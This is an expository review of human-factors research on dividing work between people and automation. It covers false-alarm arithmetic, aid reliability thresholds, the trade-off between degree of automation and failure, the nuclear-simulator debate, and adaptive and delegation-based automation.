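When deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures, a designer can do better than a list of criteria. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a formula for this choice. Either one can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. For both the person and the machine, the designer estimates how often each error will happen, multiplies that by how much harm it would do, and adds the results. The designer then gives the job to whichever has the lower total.

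If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of one check is

$$E = p\,(1-h)\,C_M + (1-p)\,f\,C_F$$

where $p$ is the probability that there is a failure to detect, $h$ is the chance of detecting it, $f$ is the chance of a false alarm when there is no failure, $C_M$ is the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. The full method also allows for the costs and benefits of correct decisions. Suppose the machine detects more failures than the human but also raises more false alarms. Setting its expected cost below the human's and rearranging gives

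$$C_M > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{f_{\text{machine}}-f_{\text{human}}}{h_{\text{machine}}-h_{\text{human}}}\cdot C_F$$

Take a failure that is present in one check in a hundred ($p = 0.01$) and a false alarm that costs 5 units. The machine detects 95% of failures and gives false alarms in 5% of normal checks. The human detects 90% and gives false alarms in 1%. The machine is then cheaper only if

$$C_M > \frac{0.99}{0.01}\cdot\frac{0.05-0.01}{0.95-0.90}\cdot 5 = 396$$

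The figure is so high because normal checks far outnumber failures. In 10,000 checks there are 100 failures, of which the machine misses 5 and the human 10. In the 9,900 normal checks, the machine raises 495 false alarms and the human 99. Choosing the machine therefore prevents 5 misses but adds 396 false alarms, which cost 1,980 units in total, or 396 units per miss prevented.

If a miss costs 100 units, the expected cost per check is about 0.15 for the human and 0.30 for the machine. If a miss costs 1,000, it is about 1.05 for the human and 0.75 for the machine. The better choice also depends heavily on how rare the failure is. If it occurs in one check in a thousand, the machine is better only if a miss costs more than 3,996 units. If it occurs in one check in ten, the miss only has to cost more than 36.

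Designers only need to judge here whether a miss is more than about 79 times as bad as a false alarm. The units cancel in that ratio, so they don't have to put a price on a crash, which they can rarely do. People can often make this comparison confidently even when they cannot agree on a value for either error.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula treats the 90% detection rate as a fixed property of the person. In the 1992 gauge experiment, people who detected faults well by hand detected far fewer once steady automation was doing most of the job. The 90% therefore applies to a person who does the whole task, not to one who backs up a machine. The basic comparison is also between a human alone and a machine alone, while most real systems use both. Sheridan and Parasuraman noted that designers can use the same method to compare different modes of automation. One of these could be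 a human working with an aid, but the error rates for that option would have to come from tests of the two together.

### Rare events and false alarms

The rarity of failures affects the operator as well as the designer's calculations. In the previous section's example, the detector had a 99% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, yet only 9% of its alarms were correct. If its false alarm rate were 5% instead, only about 2% would be correct. In 100,000 checks that include 100 events, it would correctly signal 99 events and raise 4,995 false alarms, about fifty for every true one.

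Parasuraman and Peter Hancock worked through this problem for car collision warnings in the volume that Scerbo and Mouloua edited. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well a detector can tell events from non-events from how readily it sounds the alarm. The first of these is its sensitivity,

$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

where $z$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A detector that guesses has a $d'$ of 0, and the detector in the last example has a $d'$ of about 4. How readily it sounds depends on its threshold, the amount of evidence that triggers the alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses, while $d'$ stays the same.

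Parasuraman and Hancock considered an extremely good detector, with a $d'$ of 6. If the designer sets the threshold so that only 0.1% of normal situations cause an alarm, the detector catches 99.82% of impending collisions. But if one situation in a thousand is an impending collision, only half of the alarms are true, and if one in ten thousand is, only 9% are true. They therefore advised designers to consider the share of alarms that will be true, as well as the error rates, when choosing the threshold.

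*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) notes that well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems that warn controllers of conflicts between aircraft. It describes two ways in which an operator can depend on an alarm: compliance, which means responding when it sounds, and reliance, which means assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, the familiar "cry wolf" effect, while misses reduce reliance. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler's 2024 dissertation, pooled earlier experiments and found that people were more likely to comply without checking when a larger share of the alarms was true. When the automation performed worse, they were more likely to check its advice against other information. A false alarm may thus take up an operator's time even when it does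 not lead to a wrong decision.

Designers usually prefer false alarms to misses, and experiments by Wickens and Colcombe partly support this preference. Student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while an alarm helped them watch for conflicting traffic. The alarm was right 75% of the time in both experiments, but it made as many false alarms as misses in one and four times as many in the other. When false alarms outnumbered misses, the pilots complied less with the alarm, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task, presumably because they could trust that there was no conflict when the alarm was silent. However, conflicts made up more than half of the events, so about 72% of the alarms were true even in the experiment with more false ones. When only 2% of alarms are true, pilots may well stop responding to them.

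### How reliable an aid must be

An unreliable aid can be worse than none, because people spend time on its advice and sometimes follow it when it is wrong. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find how unreliable an aid has to be before this happens. They collected 16 studies in which people did a task both without help and with an aid that sometimes failed. In every study, people could see the raw data and knew the aid was imperfect.

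The studies provided 35 comparisons. Wickens and Dixon scored each one as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, 0 if it made no significant difference, and −1 if it significantly reduced performance, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study tested several levels of reliability. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability, which they defined as the proportion of all cases the aid got right. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. On this estimate, an aid that is wrong more than about 30% of the time is more likely to reduce performance than improve it.

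The FAA wanted to use this figure to judge its Conflict Probe, a program that warns controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, so it commissioned a stricter analysis. In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because they lacked a proper comparison with unaided performance, and added three others. They replaced the five possible scores with the measured size of each effect. Their line crossed zero at 0.65, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation between results.

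The threshold also depends on just two of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues analysed. Only those two found that an aid made performance worse, so without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks. The tasks in the other studies ranged from baggage screening to driving, and many participants had no other task to do at the same time. People doing several tasks at once may depend more on a poor aid, so a single threshold for all these situations is hard to justify.

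Reliability is also a problematic measure because it counts correct silences. The detector that is right in only 2% of its alarms has a reliability of 95%, because it correctly stays silent in nearly all of the normal checks. A detector that never sounded would score 99.9%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the Conflict Probe. Its reliability was above 72% when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored and below 39% when they counted none, and they used these two figures as the top and bottom of their interval. A correct silence should count only if it gives the controller useful information, and they concluded that controllers would have to help decide which ones do.

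The 70% figure is still used as a rule of thumb, sometimes rounded up. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) puts the threshold for conflict detection aids at 75% and their reliability at 70% to 80%, which leaves little margin.

Operators may keep depending on an aid after its reliability has dropped below the threshold, even when they would do better to ignore it, as Wickens and Colcombe note. They may also make poor use of a reliable aid. McCarley (2020) gave people an aid that displayed a confidence level with each answer and had a $d'$ of 3, enough to be right about 93% of the time when events and non-events are equally common. These people combined the aid's judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

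## Whether more automation makes failures worse, 2001 to 2024

A less reliable aid fails more often, but the damage from each failure may depend on how much of the work the aid was doing. The routine-failure trade-off, which Wickens nicknamed the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder, is the claim that automating more of a task improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails.

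Testing the claim requires a definition of "more automation". The 2000 model gives a system a separate level at each of four stages, so it does not rank whole systems. In 2010 Wickens and several colleagues proposed a single ordering, the degree of automation, which rises when a system has a higher level at some stage or also automates a later stage. An aid that diagnoses a fault and recommends a repair has a higher degree of automation than one that only diagnoses. The ordering is only partial, because it does not rank an aid that does much of the analysis against one that does a little of the deciding.

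### Wrong advice about ice and targets

Ice changes how an aircraft flies, and pilots often have trouble telling where it is. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom relied mainly on sight to detect it. Pilots cannot always see every surface, particularly the tailplane, and they see less at night. An autopilot can also mask the ice's effect on the controls. Misjudging which surface is iced is dangerous because the two main kinds of icing call for nearly opposite responses. If ice has stalled the wing, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. If it has stalled the tailplane, the nose drops by itself and the pilot has to pull it up.

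Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two displays for a system that would make this diagnosis. The status display showed which kind of icing the aircraft had, and the command display also showed what to do about it. Twenty-seven pilots, nine with each display and nine with no aid, each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. The researchers varied whether the aid was right, how familiar the icing condition was, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

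Pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots without one when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong, mainly because they followed the display even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The loss was larger with the command display, and larger still when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display is safer for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Each group had only nine pilots, but they were airline pilots in a realistic simulator, which is rare in this research. The result fits the argument behind the 2000 model that choosing an action gives a person one more chance to notice a mistake.

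Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published a similar result in 2007. In a simulated military command task, 18 people decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. They worked unaided, with an aid that organised the information, or with one of three decision aids, the most automated of which recommended a single best choice. Every aid helped when it was right. When the aids were wrong, people chose less accurately than they did unaided, and accuracy fell most with the single recommendation. Wrong information from the information aid also reduced accuracy when the researchers made the aids less reliable overall.

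### Faults in a simulated space capsule

In these two experiments the aid kept running but gave wrong advice. An aid can also stop working, leaving a person to do the whole job by hand. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied both kinds of failure in one experiment. After a day of training, 56 engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself, but valves leaked or jammed and sensors broke. When this happened, the students had to work out the cause, order the right repair and control the affected gas by hand for the minute the repair took. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

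All the students worked by hand for the first 40-minute block, which contained six faults. For the next three blocks, one group of 14 continued by hand and three groups of 14 got an aid. All three aids displayed the same diagnosis. One did only that, one also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated one carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. In the fifth block, everyone worked by hand again.

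While the aids worked, students with any of them diagnosed nearly all faults correctly, compared with 91% in the manual group. With the most automated aid, the oxygen level was outside its target range for 103 seconds on average, compared with 138 seconds with the list of actions and 143 with only a diagnosis. All the aids gave the same diagnosis, but students with the most automated one spent less time checking it and so ordered the correct repair after 21 seconds instead of 28. For the most complicated faults, checking meant testing the system's response to a control action as well as reading gauges, and these students tended to skip that test.

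When the researchers took the aids away, the three groups diagnosed faults at least as well as they had at the start. The two groups that had kept controlling the oxygen themselves had improved considerably at it since the first block, while the group whose aid had controlled it had got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues tested this difference by combining the two less automated groups, and they described the evidence for it as weak. If the difference is real, people lost the benefit of practice only in the part of the job that the aid had taken over.

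An earlier experiment on almost the same simulation had a different result. Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2002 that people whose aid acted unless they vetoed it coped better after a breakdown than people whose aid only recommended actions. The people with the veto had used the fixed wait before each action to check the diagnosis. Strong practice effects and differences in time pressure make the comparison hard to interpret, but it suggests that the effect of a highly automated aid depends partly on how people use the time it gives them.

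Manzey and colleagues tested wrong advice by adding a seventh fault to the fourth block, which every aid misdiagnosed. Six of the 14 students with only a diagnosis accepted the false diagnosis, as did seven of those who also had a list of actions and five of those with the most automated aid. In the manual group, only one of 14 got this fault wrong. The aids therefore caused many errors, but the number did not depend on the degree of automation. This differs from the icing and targeting results, perhaps because the diagnosis here largely determined the repair, so students made the important decision when they accepted it, whichever aid they had.

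Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it, so checking more readings would not have helped them. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, as if something had puzzled them, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked each student what they had looked at and what they had seen. They concluded that people can follow wrong advice for three reasons: they have not checked completely, they have looked at the evidence without taking it in, or they have noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway.

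### Pooling eighteen experiments

By 2014 the experimental results conflicted enough that Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tried to combine them. They found 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few had reported effect sizes, so a standard meta-analysis, which averages effect sizes, would have excluded many of them. The researchers instead ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with unaided work at the bottom, and then by each outcome. Two conditions tied on an outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

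Kendall's tau ($\tau$) measures how far two such rankings agree. Suppose that an experiment allows $N$ comparisons between pairs of conditions. In $C$ of them the more automated condition also ranks higher on the outcome, in $D$ it ranks lower, and in $T$ the two conditions tie. Then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{N\,(N-T)}}$$

The result, $\tau$, is 1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher outcome and −1 if every increase goes with a lower one. In the capsule experiment, the four conditions make six pairs. For routine performance, the more automated condition was better in five pairs, and the two less automated aids tied, so $\tau = 5/\sqrt{6\cdot5} = 0.91$. For manual work after the aids were gone, the three aided groups make three pairs. The group with the most automated aid did worse than each of the other two, which tied, so $\tau = -2/\sqrt{3\cdot2} = -0.82$. Both figures match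 those Onnasch and colleagues published.

They then averaged the values across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

| Outcome | Experiments | Mean $\tau$ | One-tailed $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 | 0.042 |
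| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

All five averages are in the direction the trade-off predicts, and Onnasch and colleagues wrote that conventional wisdom had become "statistical wisdom". The benefit in routine performance is much better established than the costs. The $p$ values come from one-tailed tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. That is defensible for a prediction made in advance, but two-tailed tests would double the $p$ values and leave only routine performance below the usual limit of 0.05. The $p$ value for workload is above that limit even on the one-tailed test. Two experiments found that workload rose strongly with the degree of automation, six found that it fell, and four found no relation.

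The 0.51 also partly measures whether having an aid is better than having none, because the rankings include unaided work. In the capsule experiment, three of the five favourable pairs compared an aid with no aid. An experiment can therefore score well if its aids are useful, even if the more automated aids are hardly better than the less automated ones. Coding by significance also discards information. A large difference counts the same as a barely detectable one, and a real difference in a small experiment may count as a tie.

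"Failure" in the second row of the table means a complete breakdown, after which people had to work by hand. Wrong advice was supposed to count under situation awareness, since someone who follows it has not realised that the aid is mistaken. But the icing and targeting experiments have no value in either row. Both found that wrong advice did more harm when the aid was more automated, yet the analysis includes only their routine scores of 1 and 0.84, which count on the benefit side. The averages therefore leave out their evidence for the trade-off.

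### The claimed boundary

The meta-analysis is best known for its claim that people become much more vulnerable to breakdowns when the machine starts to help choose actions. Onnasch and colleagues looked at the six experiments in which the degree of automation crossed from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. In these, the average for routine performance rose to 0.68 and the average for manual performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The group suggested that choosing one's own actions maintains awareness, much as people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read.

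However, only two of the six experiments have a published value for manual performance after a breakdown: the capsule experiment (−0.82) and a 2011 experiment by the same three researchers, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (−1). Their average is −0.91, so the −0.90 appears to come from these two alone. Onnasch and Manzey were also two of the four researchers who did the meta-analysis. Two experiments from one group are weak evidence for a general boundary in human performance, though the overlap is no reason to doubt their data.

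The capsule experiment does not show a drop at that boundary either. Students whose aid had recommended actions later coped by hand as well as students whose aid had only diagnosed the fault. The drop came one stage later, between aids that recommended actions and aids that carried them out. A ranking across all the stages gives a strongly negative $\tau$ wherever the drop occurs, so $\tau$ cannot show where it is.

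The two experiments also strongly influence the overall result. Without them, the remaining seven values for manual performance after a breakdown average about −0.17, and the same one-tailed test no longer distinguishes them from zero. These seven include −0.84 from Endsley and Kiris's experiment on loss of awareness and 0.03 from Endsley and Kaber's test of ten levels.

Onnasch and colleagues also used their results to challenge the advice, popular since the 1990s, to prefer intermediate levels of automation. They argued that each increase in automation seems to add some risk, so there is no level up to which automation brings benefits without added risk. A correlation between rankings cannot establish this. The capsule experiment's score is among the most negative, even though all of the harm it measured came with the last increase. They more cautiously recommend that, if it matters that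 people can take over by hand, designers should keep them somewhat involved in both choosing and carrying out actions. The capsule experiment supports keeping people involved in carrying out actions, and the icing and targeting experiments support keeping them involved in choosing, although those two measured responses to wrong advice rather than to a breakdown.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

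In most of the 18 experiments, the participants were students who had learned an artificial task in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four used other participants: airline pilots in the icing experiment, air traffic controllers in one by Metzger and Parasuraman, and military personnel in two drone experiments. With more automation, routine performance was better among the pilots, worse in one of the drone experiments, and not significantly different in the other two experiments. None of the three experiments that measured situation awareness found an effect. Only the controllers had a score for manual work after a breakdown, and it was zero. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted the trade-off for simple laboratory tasks but saw little evidence for it in complex work.

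A null result in such small experiments is weak evidence, as Mica Endsley objected in 2024. One of the drone experiments had six participants and the other had three in each condition. Both showed trends toward the trade-off, but neither trend was significant ($p$ = 0.16 and 0.07). The 20 controllers did better with their aid when it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse with it than by hand, but not significantly ($p$ = 0.14).

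Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and behaviour of a whole nuclear power plant. A computerised procedure system helped the crews carry out their operating procedures. Each crew worked with four degrees of automation, from doing everything by hand to using the system's most automated version.

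Every session began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to isolate it by closing the block valve. Then a further disturbance, such as a steam leak, triggered the relief system, and an automatic reactor shutdown later triggered it again. Each time, the crew had to deal with the stuck valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant. The researchers changed which valve failed and which disturbance followed between sessions.

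The degree of automation had no significant effect on how well the crews handled the fault or on their workload. Situation awareness increased with automation ($p$ = 0.01), the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in situation awareness scores.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested their claim, because a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. An aid that helps crews manage faults may well help them more when it does more, but what happens when the aid itself fails is a separate question. Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier article lends this objection some support. Its results table includes what appears to be the same experiment, and lists the crews' performance as routine and leaves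 the column for manual work after a breakdown empty. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2020 article reported no measure of routine performance, so readers could not compare performance in good and bad conditions, which a test of the trade-off requires.

Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness. At the end of each session, operators rated how important each of eight plant parameters had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator may know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews themselves reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased, which is consistent with the trade-off. Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a real difference in performance.

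Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and stood by their conclusion. To address concerns about the amount of data, they added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments. The larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, and it again detected no effect on response time or task performance ($p$ = 0.78 and 0.70). Their complaint about a double standard on awareness was also fair, because the meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures such as following wrong advice.

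Their answer on numbers is a good one, but the crews in the experiment never lost the procedure system or received a wrong instruction from it. The results count against a broad claim that people with more automation handle every kind of trouble worse, but they do not show how a licensed crew would manage if a highly automated aid broke down. Endsley disagreed with Wickens on this point. She thought the stuck valve was a realistic test because plant equipment often fails while the automation that depends on it keeps running. But she accepted his other objections and added that the crews probably expected a stuck valve after the first session. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had not simply learned the answer, because some never found it and others took much longer than their colleagues to apply it.

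The two sides also interpret the trade-off differently. Jamieson and Skraaning read it as a universal prediction, which a few good experiments with null results are enough to discredit. Endsley reads it as a statement about probabilities: more automation makes takeover problems more likely, and competing tasks, training and display design affect how likely. Her version is more plausible but harder to refute, because almost any null result can be explained by one of these other factors. She also cited Valerie Gawron's review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. By Endsley's count, pilots had lost awareness or been out of the loop in 58% of them. This shows that experienced crews do have these problems, but not that more automation makes them more common, since the review did not cover uneventful flights or compare degrees of automation.

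Parts of the trade-off have reasonable support. In two of the three experiments described above, one of them with airline pilots, wrong advice did more harm when it named an action. In the capsule experiment, students who had stopped controlling the oxygen by hand were slightly worse at it two hours later, and skill may decline much further over months on a real job. The evidence does not show that harm rises smoothly with each added degree of automation, or that a sharp boundary between analysis and choice holds for every task.

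### What counts as a failure

The argument over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to ask what researchers mean by automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that some definitions are too narrow and others too broad. Under a narrow definition, automation fails only when it stops working or malfunctions, so a system that works as specified has not failed even if it causes a crash. Under the broader definition that Sebok and Wickens proposed in 2017, it fails whenever it does something the operator did not expect. This covers so much that two experiments on "failure" may have almost nothing in common.

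One of their examples is Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed on its approach to Amsterdam in 2009. A faulty altimeter indicated that the Boeing 737 was already at ground level. Because of this false reading, the automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle, as it was designed to do during a landing, and the crew noticed the loss of speed too late.

Skraaning and Jamieson call this a systemic failure, because it arises from the connection between the automation and the equipment around it. In an elementary failure, the automation itself loses a function, for example through a programming error or a loss of power. A third category covers failures in how people and automation interact, such as when a hidden mode changes how the system behaves. In their view, experimenters had concentrated on elementary failures, usually a sudden and unexplained loss of help, so the experiments were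 a poor guide to accidents like the one at Amsterdam.

Fifteen commentaries appeared with the article in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. In one, Kanaan and Donmez checked the claim about experimenters against research on automated driving. They classified the failures in 93 studies and found that 82 involved unexpected or hidden modes, which Skraaning and Jamieson count as breakdowns in interaction, while only two involved systemic failures. The driving experiments were therefore also narrow, but they concentrated on a different kind of failure than Skraaning and Jamieson expected.

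Other commentators doubted that the automation was the right thing to classify. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) used aviation cases to argue that human factors specialists should mainly specify how the display conveys what the automation is doing, both when it breaks down and when it performs as designed. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) argued that the concept of automation failure becomes less useful as analysts draw the system's boundary more widely, and recommended keeping several definitions for different purposes. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a complementary classification based on an established division of human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. It also observed that operators care mainly about which functions they have lost. A pilot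 whose automatic throttle has closed at the wrong moment, for example, has to restore speed at once, whatever the cause.

That observation raises the question of whether people respond differently to different kinds of failure, which nobody in the exchange could answer. Endsley noted that there was no evidence that they do. The psychologist Shayne Loft pointed out that Skraaning and Jamieson's categories do not address the question, and he also criticized laboratory experiments, including his own. Participants usually meet a fixed number of failures at random moments, so they can learn only how often an aid fails. The pilots and military operators he had observed learn when it fails, for example in particular conditions, and prepare to step in. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how badly experienced people cope with failures they can anticipate. They may also understate the difficulty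 of a failure that comes once in several years, because few experiments stop after the first failure, and people detect later ones more easily. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that evidence about different kinds of failure was missing, and reported that they had begun simulator experiments on how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures.

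## Alternatives to a fixed level, 1996 to 2020

Most of the experiments on the routine-failure trade-off gave each participant one degree of automation and kept it fixed until the aid failed. In real work, the workload varies. An air traffic controller with three aircraft at four in the morning has attention to spare and could benefit from practice at resolving conflicts by hand. At four in the afternoon, the same controller may have more traffic than anyone could manage unaided. Some researchers therefore proposed changing the level during work, while others concluded that levels were a poor design tool.

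### Triggers for adaptive automation

Automation is adaptive if the system changes the level, and adaptable if the operator does. Many writers use "adaptive" for both, as O'Hara and Higgins (2020) do in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

An adaptive system needs a trigger, a condition for taking over part of the job or handing it back. The simplest is a critical event. When a reactor shuts down, for example, the system might take over routine checks because the crew is about to be busy. This requires no measurement of the crew, but it gives a calm expert and an exhausted novice the same help. A system can instead score the operator's performance and add automation when the score drops below a threshold, but then help arrives only after performance has declined.

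Physiological signals may give an earlier warning. In the 1990s, Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA computed an index of engagement from the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp:

$$E = \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \theta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of fast rhythms that accompany alertness, and $\alpha$ and $\theta$ are the strengths of slower rhythms that are more common in relaxed or drowsy people. The system automates a task when the index rises and returns it to the operator when the index falls. Speaking and strong emotion also affect these signals, which vary a lot between people. Instead of measuring the operator, a system can use a model that adds up the demands of the tasks in progress and predicts when they will be too much. Designers can also combine several triggers, so that an error in one is less likely to cause a wrong switch.

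If the automation turns on and off at a single workload threshold, it will switch repeatedly when the operator's workload hovers near that threshold. One solution is to set a higher threshold for turning it on than for turning it off. Another is to wait briefly before switching, to see whether the change in workload lasts.

O'Hara and Higgins point out that many experiments cannot show whether good timing helps, because they compared adaptive automation only with unaided work. In one, operators of four simulated drones did 50% better when physiological signals switched on an aid, but the aid might have helped as much if it had always been on. Another experiment avoided this problem by giving students help with a tracking task when their EEG showed rising workload, while other students got the same help either on that group's schedule or at random. Those whose own EEG controlled the help tracked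 better and reported less workload than the others, so the timing did matter.

Adaptive automation has had mixed results in comparisons with automation that stays on. In a 2009 experiment, students supervising simulated air and ground vehicles had automatic target recognition either all the time or only when their own detection of changes had dropped. They detected more changes with the adaptive version and rated their workload lower. But in a 2011 experiment with simulated ground robots, a higher level of automation helped whether or not people were busy, and switching between levels made busy people perform worse.

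### Brief returns to manual control

Adaptive automation can also give work back to an operator who has stopped checking. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with much the same tasks as the 1992 complacency experiment. Each participant completed three 30-minute sessions. One group did the normally automated gauge task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. Participants in another group did so only if they had caught too few of the automation's failures. Control groups kept the automation throughout.

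Every group detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more during the remaining 40 minutes of automation. Bainbridge had recommended a short period of hand control in every shift to preserve skill, and a similar measure improved monitoring too. Since the preset time also worked, a designer who cannot measure each operator's monitoring could schedule manual periods at set times. However, the experiment lasted only an afternoon, and the benefit might fade as the returns to manual control become routine.

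In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) studied how the level of automation interacts with the time spent under automation. Participants did a control task while monitoring something else. A low, intermediate or high level of automation ran for 20%, 40% or 60% of the session, and participants did the control task by hand for the rest. Other conditions were entirely manual or entirely automated. The dissertation *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* seems to describe the same experiment. It lists 30 participants and five levels from Endsley and Kaber's scale, from batch processing to full automation.

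The level of automation mainly affected the control task. Performance was best at a low level, while awareness was higher at intermediate levels but brought neither better performance nor less workload. The share of time under automation mainly affected the rest of the job. When the computer ran the control task for longer, people felt less workload and monitored the other task better. The two effects did not simply add up, because the level with the best performance did not do best at the longest automated share. A designer therefore can't choose the level from one experiment and the schedule from another.

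O'Hara and Higgins do not count changes on a fixed schedule as adaptive automation, because a schedule may withdraw help at the busiest moment. The change itself can also be disruptive. In an experiment with the video game Tetris, switching an aid on or off interrupted players' mental rotation of the falling blocks. By contrast, Parasuraman and colleagues had found in 1991 that 24 people without pilot training benefited from short periods of automation and did no worse when they returned to manual control. The harm may depend on whether the change interrupts a thought.

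### Delegation by plays

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman argued in 2007 that operators should be able to delegate to automation as flexibly as they would to human subordinates. They based their design, Playbook, on team sports. A coach can call a play by name because the players have already learned it, and can add instructions when needed.

A delegation interface requires the operator and the computer to share a model of the work. The model breaks each play into subtasks, and those into smaller ones. If an operator who wants a drone to watch a bridge calls the "watch" play and marks the bridge on a map, the computer chooses the aircraft, route, height and camera angle. An operator who knows of a danger on the east bank can tell the computer to keep the drone west of the river. One who wants to see under the bridge can specify the aircraft, orbit and camera angle, and leave only the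 flying to the computer. A planning program checks whether the instructions are feasible, for example whether the drone has enough fuel, and fills in whatever the operator left open.

The operator can therefore set a different level of automation for each part of the task by giving more or less detail, and does not have to choose one level for the whole mission in advance.

Early evidence came from RoboFlag, a simulated game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. In experiments that Parasuraman, Scott Galster and colleagues published in 2005, one person supervised up to eight robots. Participants could send robots to points on a map, call plays such as patrolling the border, or do both. They won more often and finished faster when they had both options than when they had only one. Plays saved time, and manual control let people work around a play that did not suit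 the opponent's tactics. The results support giving people a choice between plays and manual control. But these plays were much simpler than those of the full Playbook, so the experiments provide little evidence about letting people specify any amount of detail. Other researchers later used plays to direct swarms of real robots.

O'Hara and Higgins describe a similar experiment with simulated drones. Participants had only manual control, could choose between manual control and partial automation, or could also choose an autonomous mode that needed their approval only to launch weapons. They tracked more targets when they had more options. When the automation could not handle an event, they did the affected part of the job manually and increased the automation on the rest. They handled the event about as quickly in all conditions. But no group had a fixed level of automation, so participants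 may have done better because more automation was available, not because they could choose it.

### Surprise or extra work

Miller and Parasuraman described a trade-off between workload and unpredictability. For automation of a given competence, operators can either put more work into instructing it or leave more decisions to it and be less sure of what it will do.

Adaptive automation is unpredictable, and the worst form of this problem is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. For example, a computer that has been passing aircraft on to the next sector might give that job back to the controller during a quiet spell. If the controller doesn't notice, nobody passes the aircraft on. Research reviewed by O'Hara and Higgins suggests that people monitor mode changes poorly and often do not know that one has happened.

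Adaptable automation avoids most of these surprises, but the operator has to set it up. If setting up a play takes 20 seconds and the play then saves 5 seconds of work per minute, it must run for four minutes before the operator saves any time overall. Operators also tend to do this setup when they are already busy, since that is when help is most useful. Some reasonably decide to do the task manually instead.

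In a 2012 experiment, students supervised several simulated vehicles while either they or a performance trigger changed the level of automation. They performed better and felt more confident when they made the changes themselves, but their workload was higher. In a 2013 experiment with a simulated robot arm, a combination worked best. The system changed the level when performance dropped, and the operator could also change it or override the system. Participants preferred their own changes, partly because the system's changes sometimes confused them.

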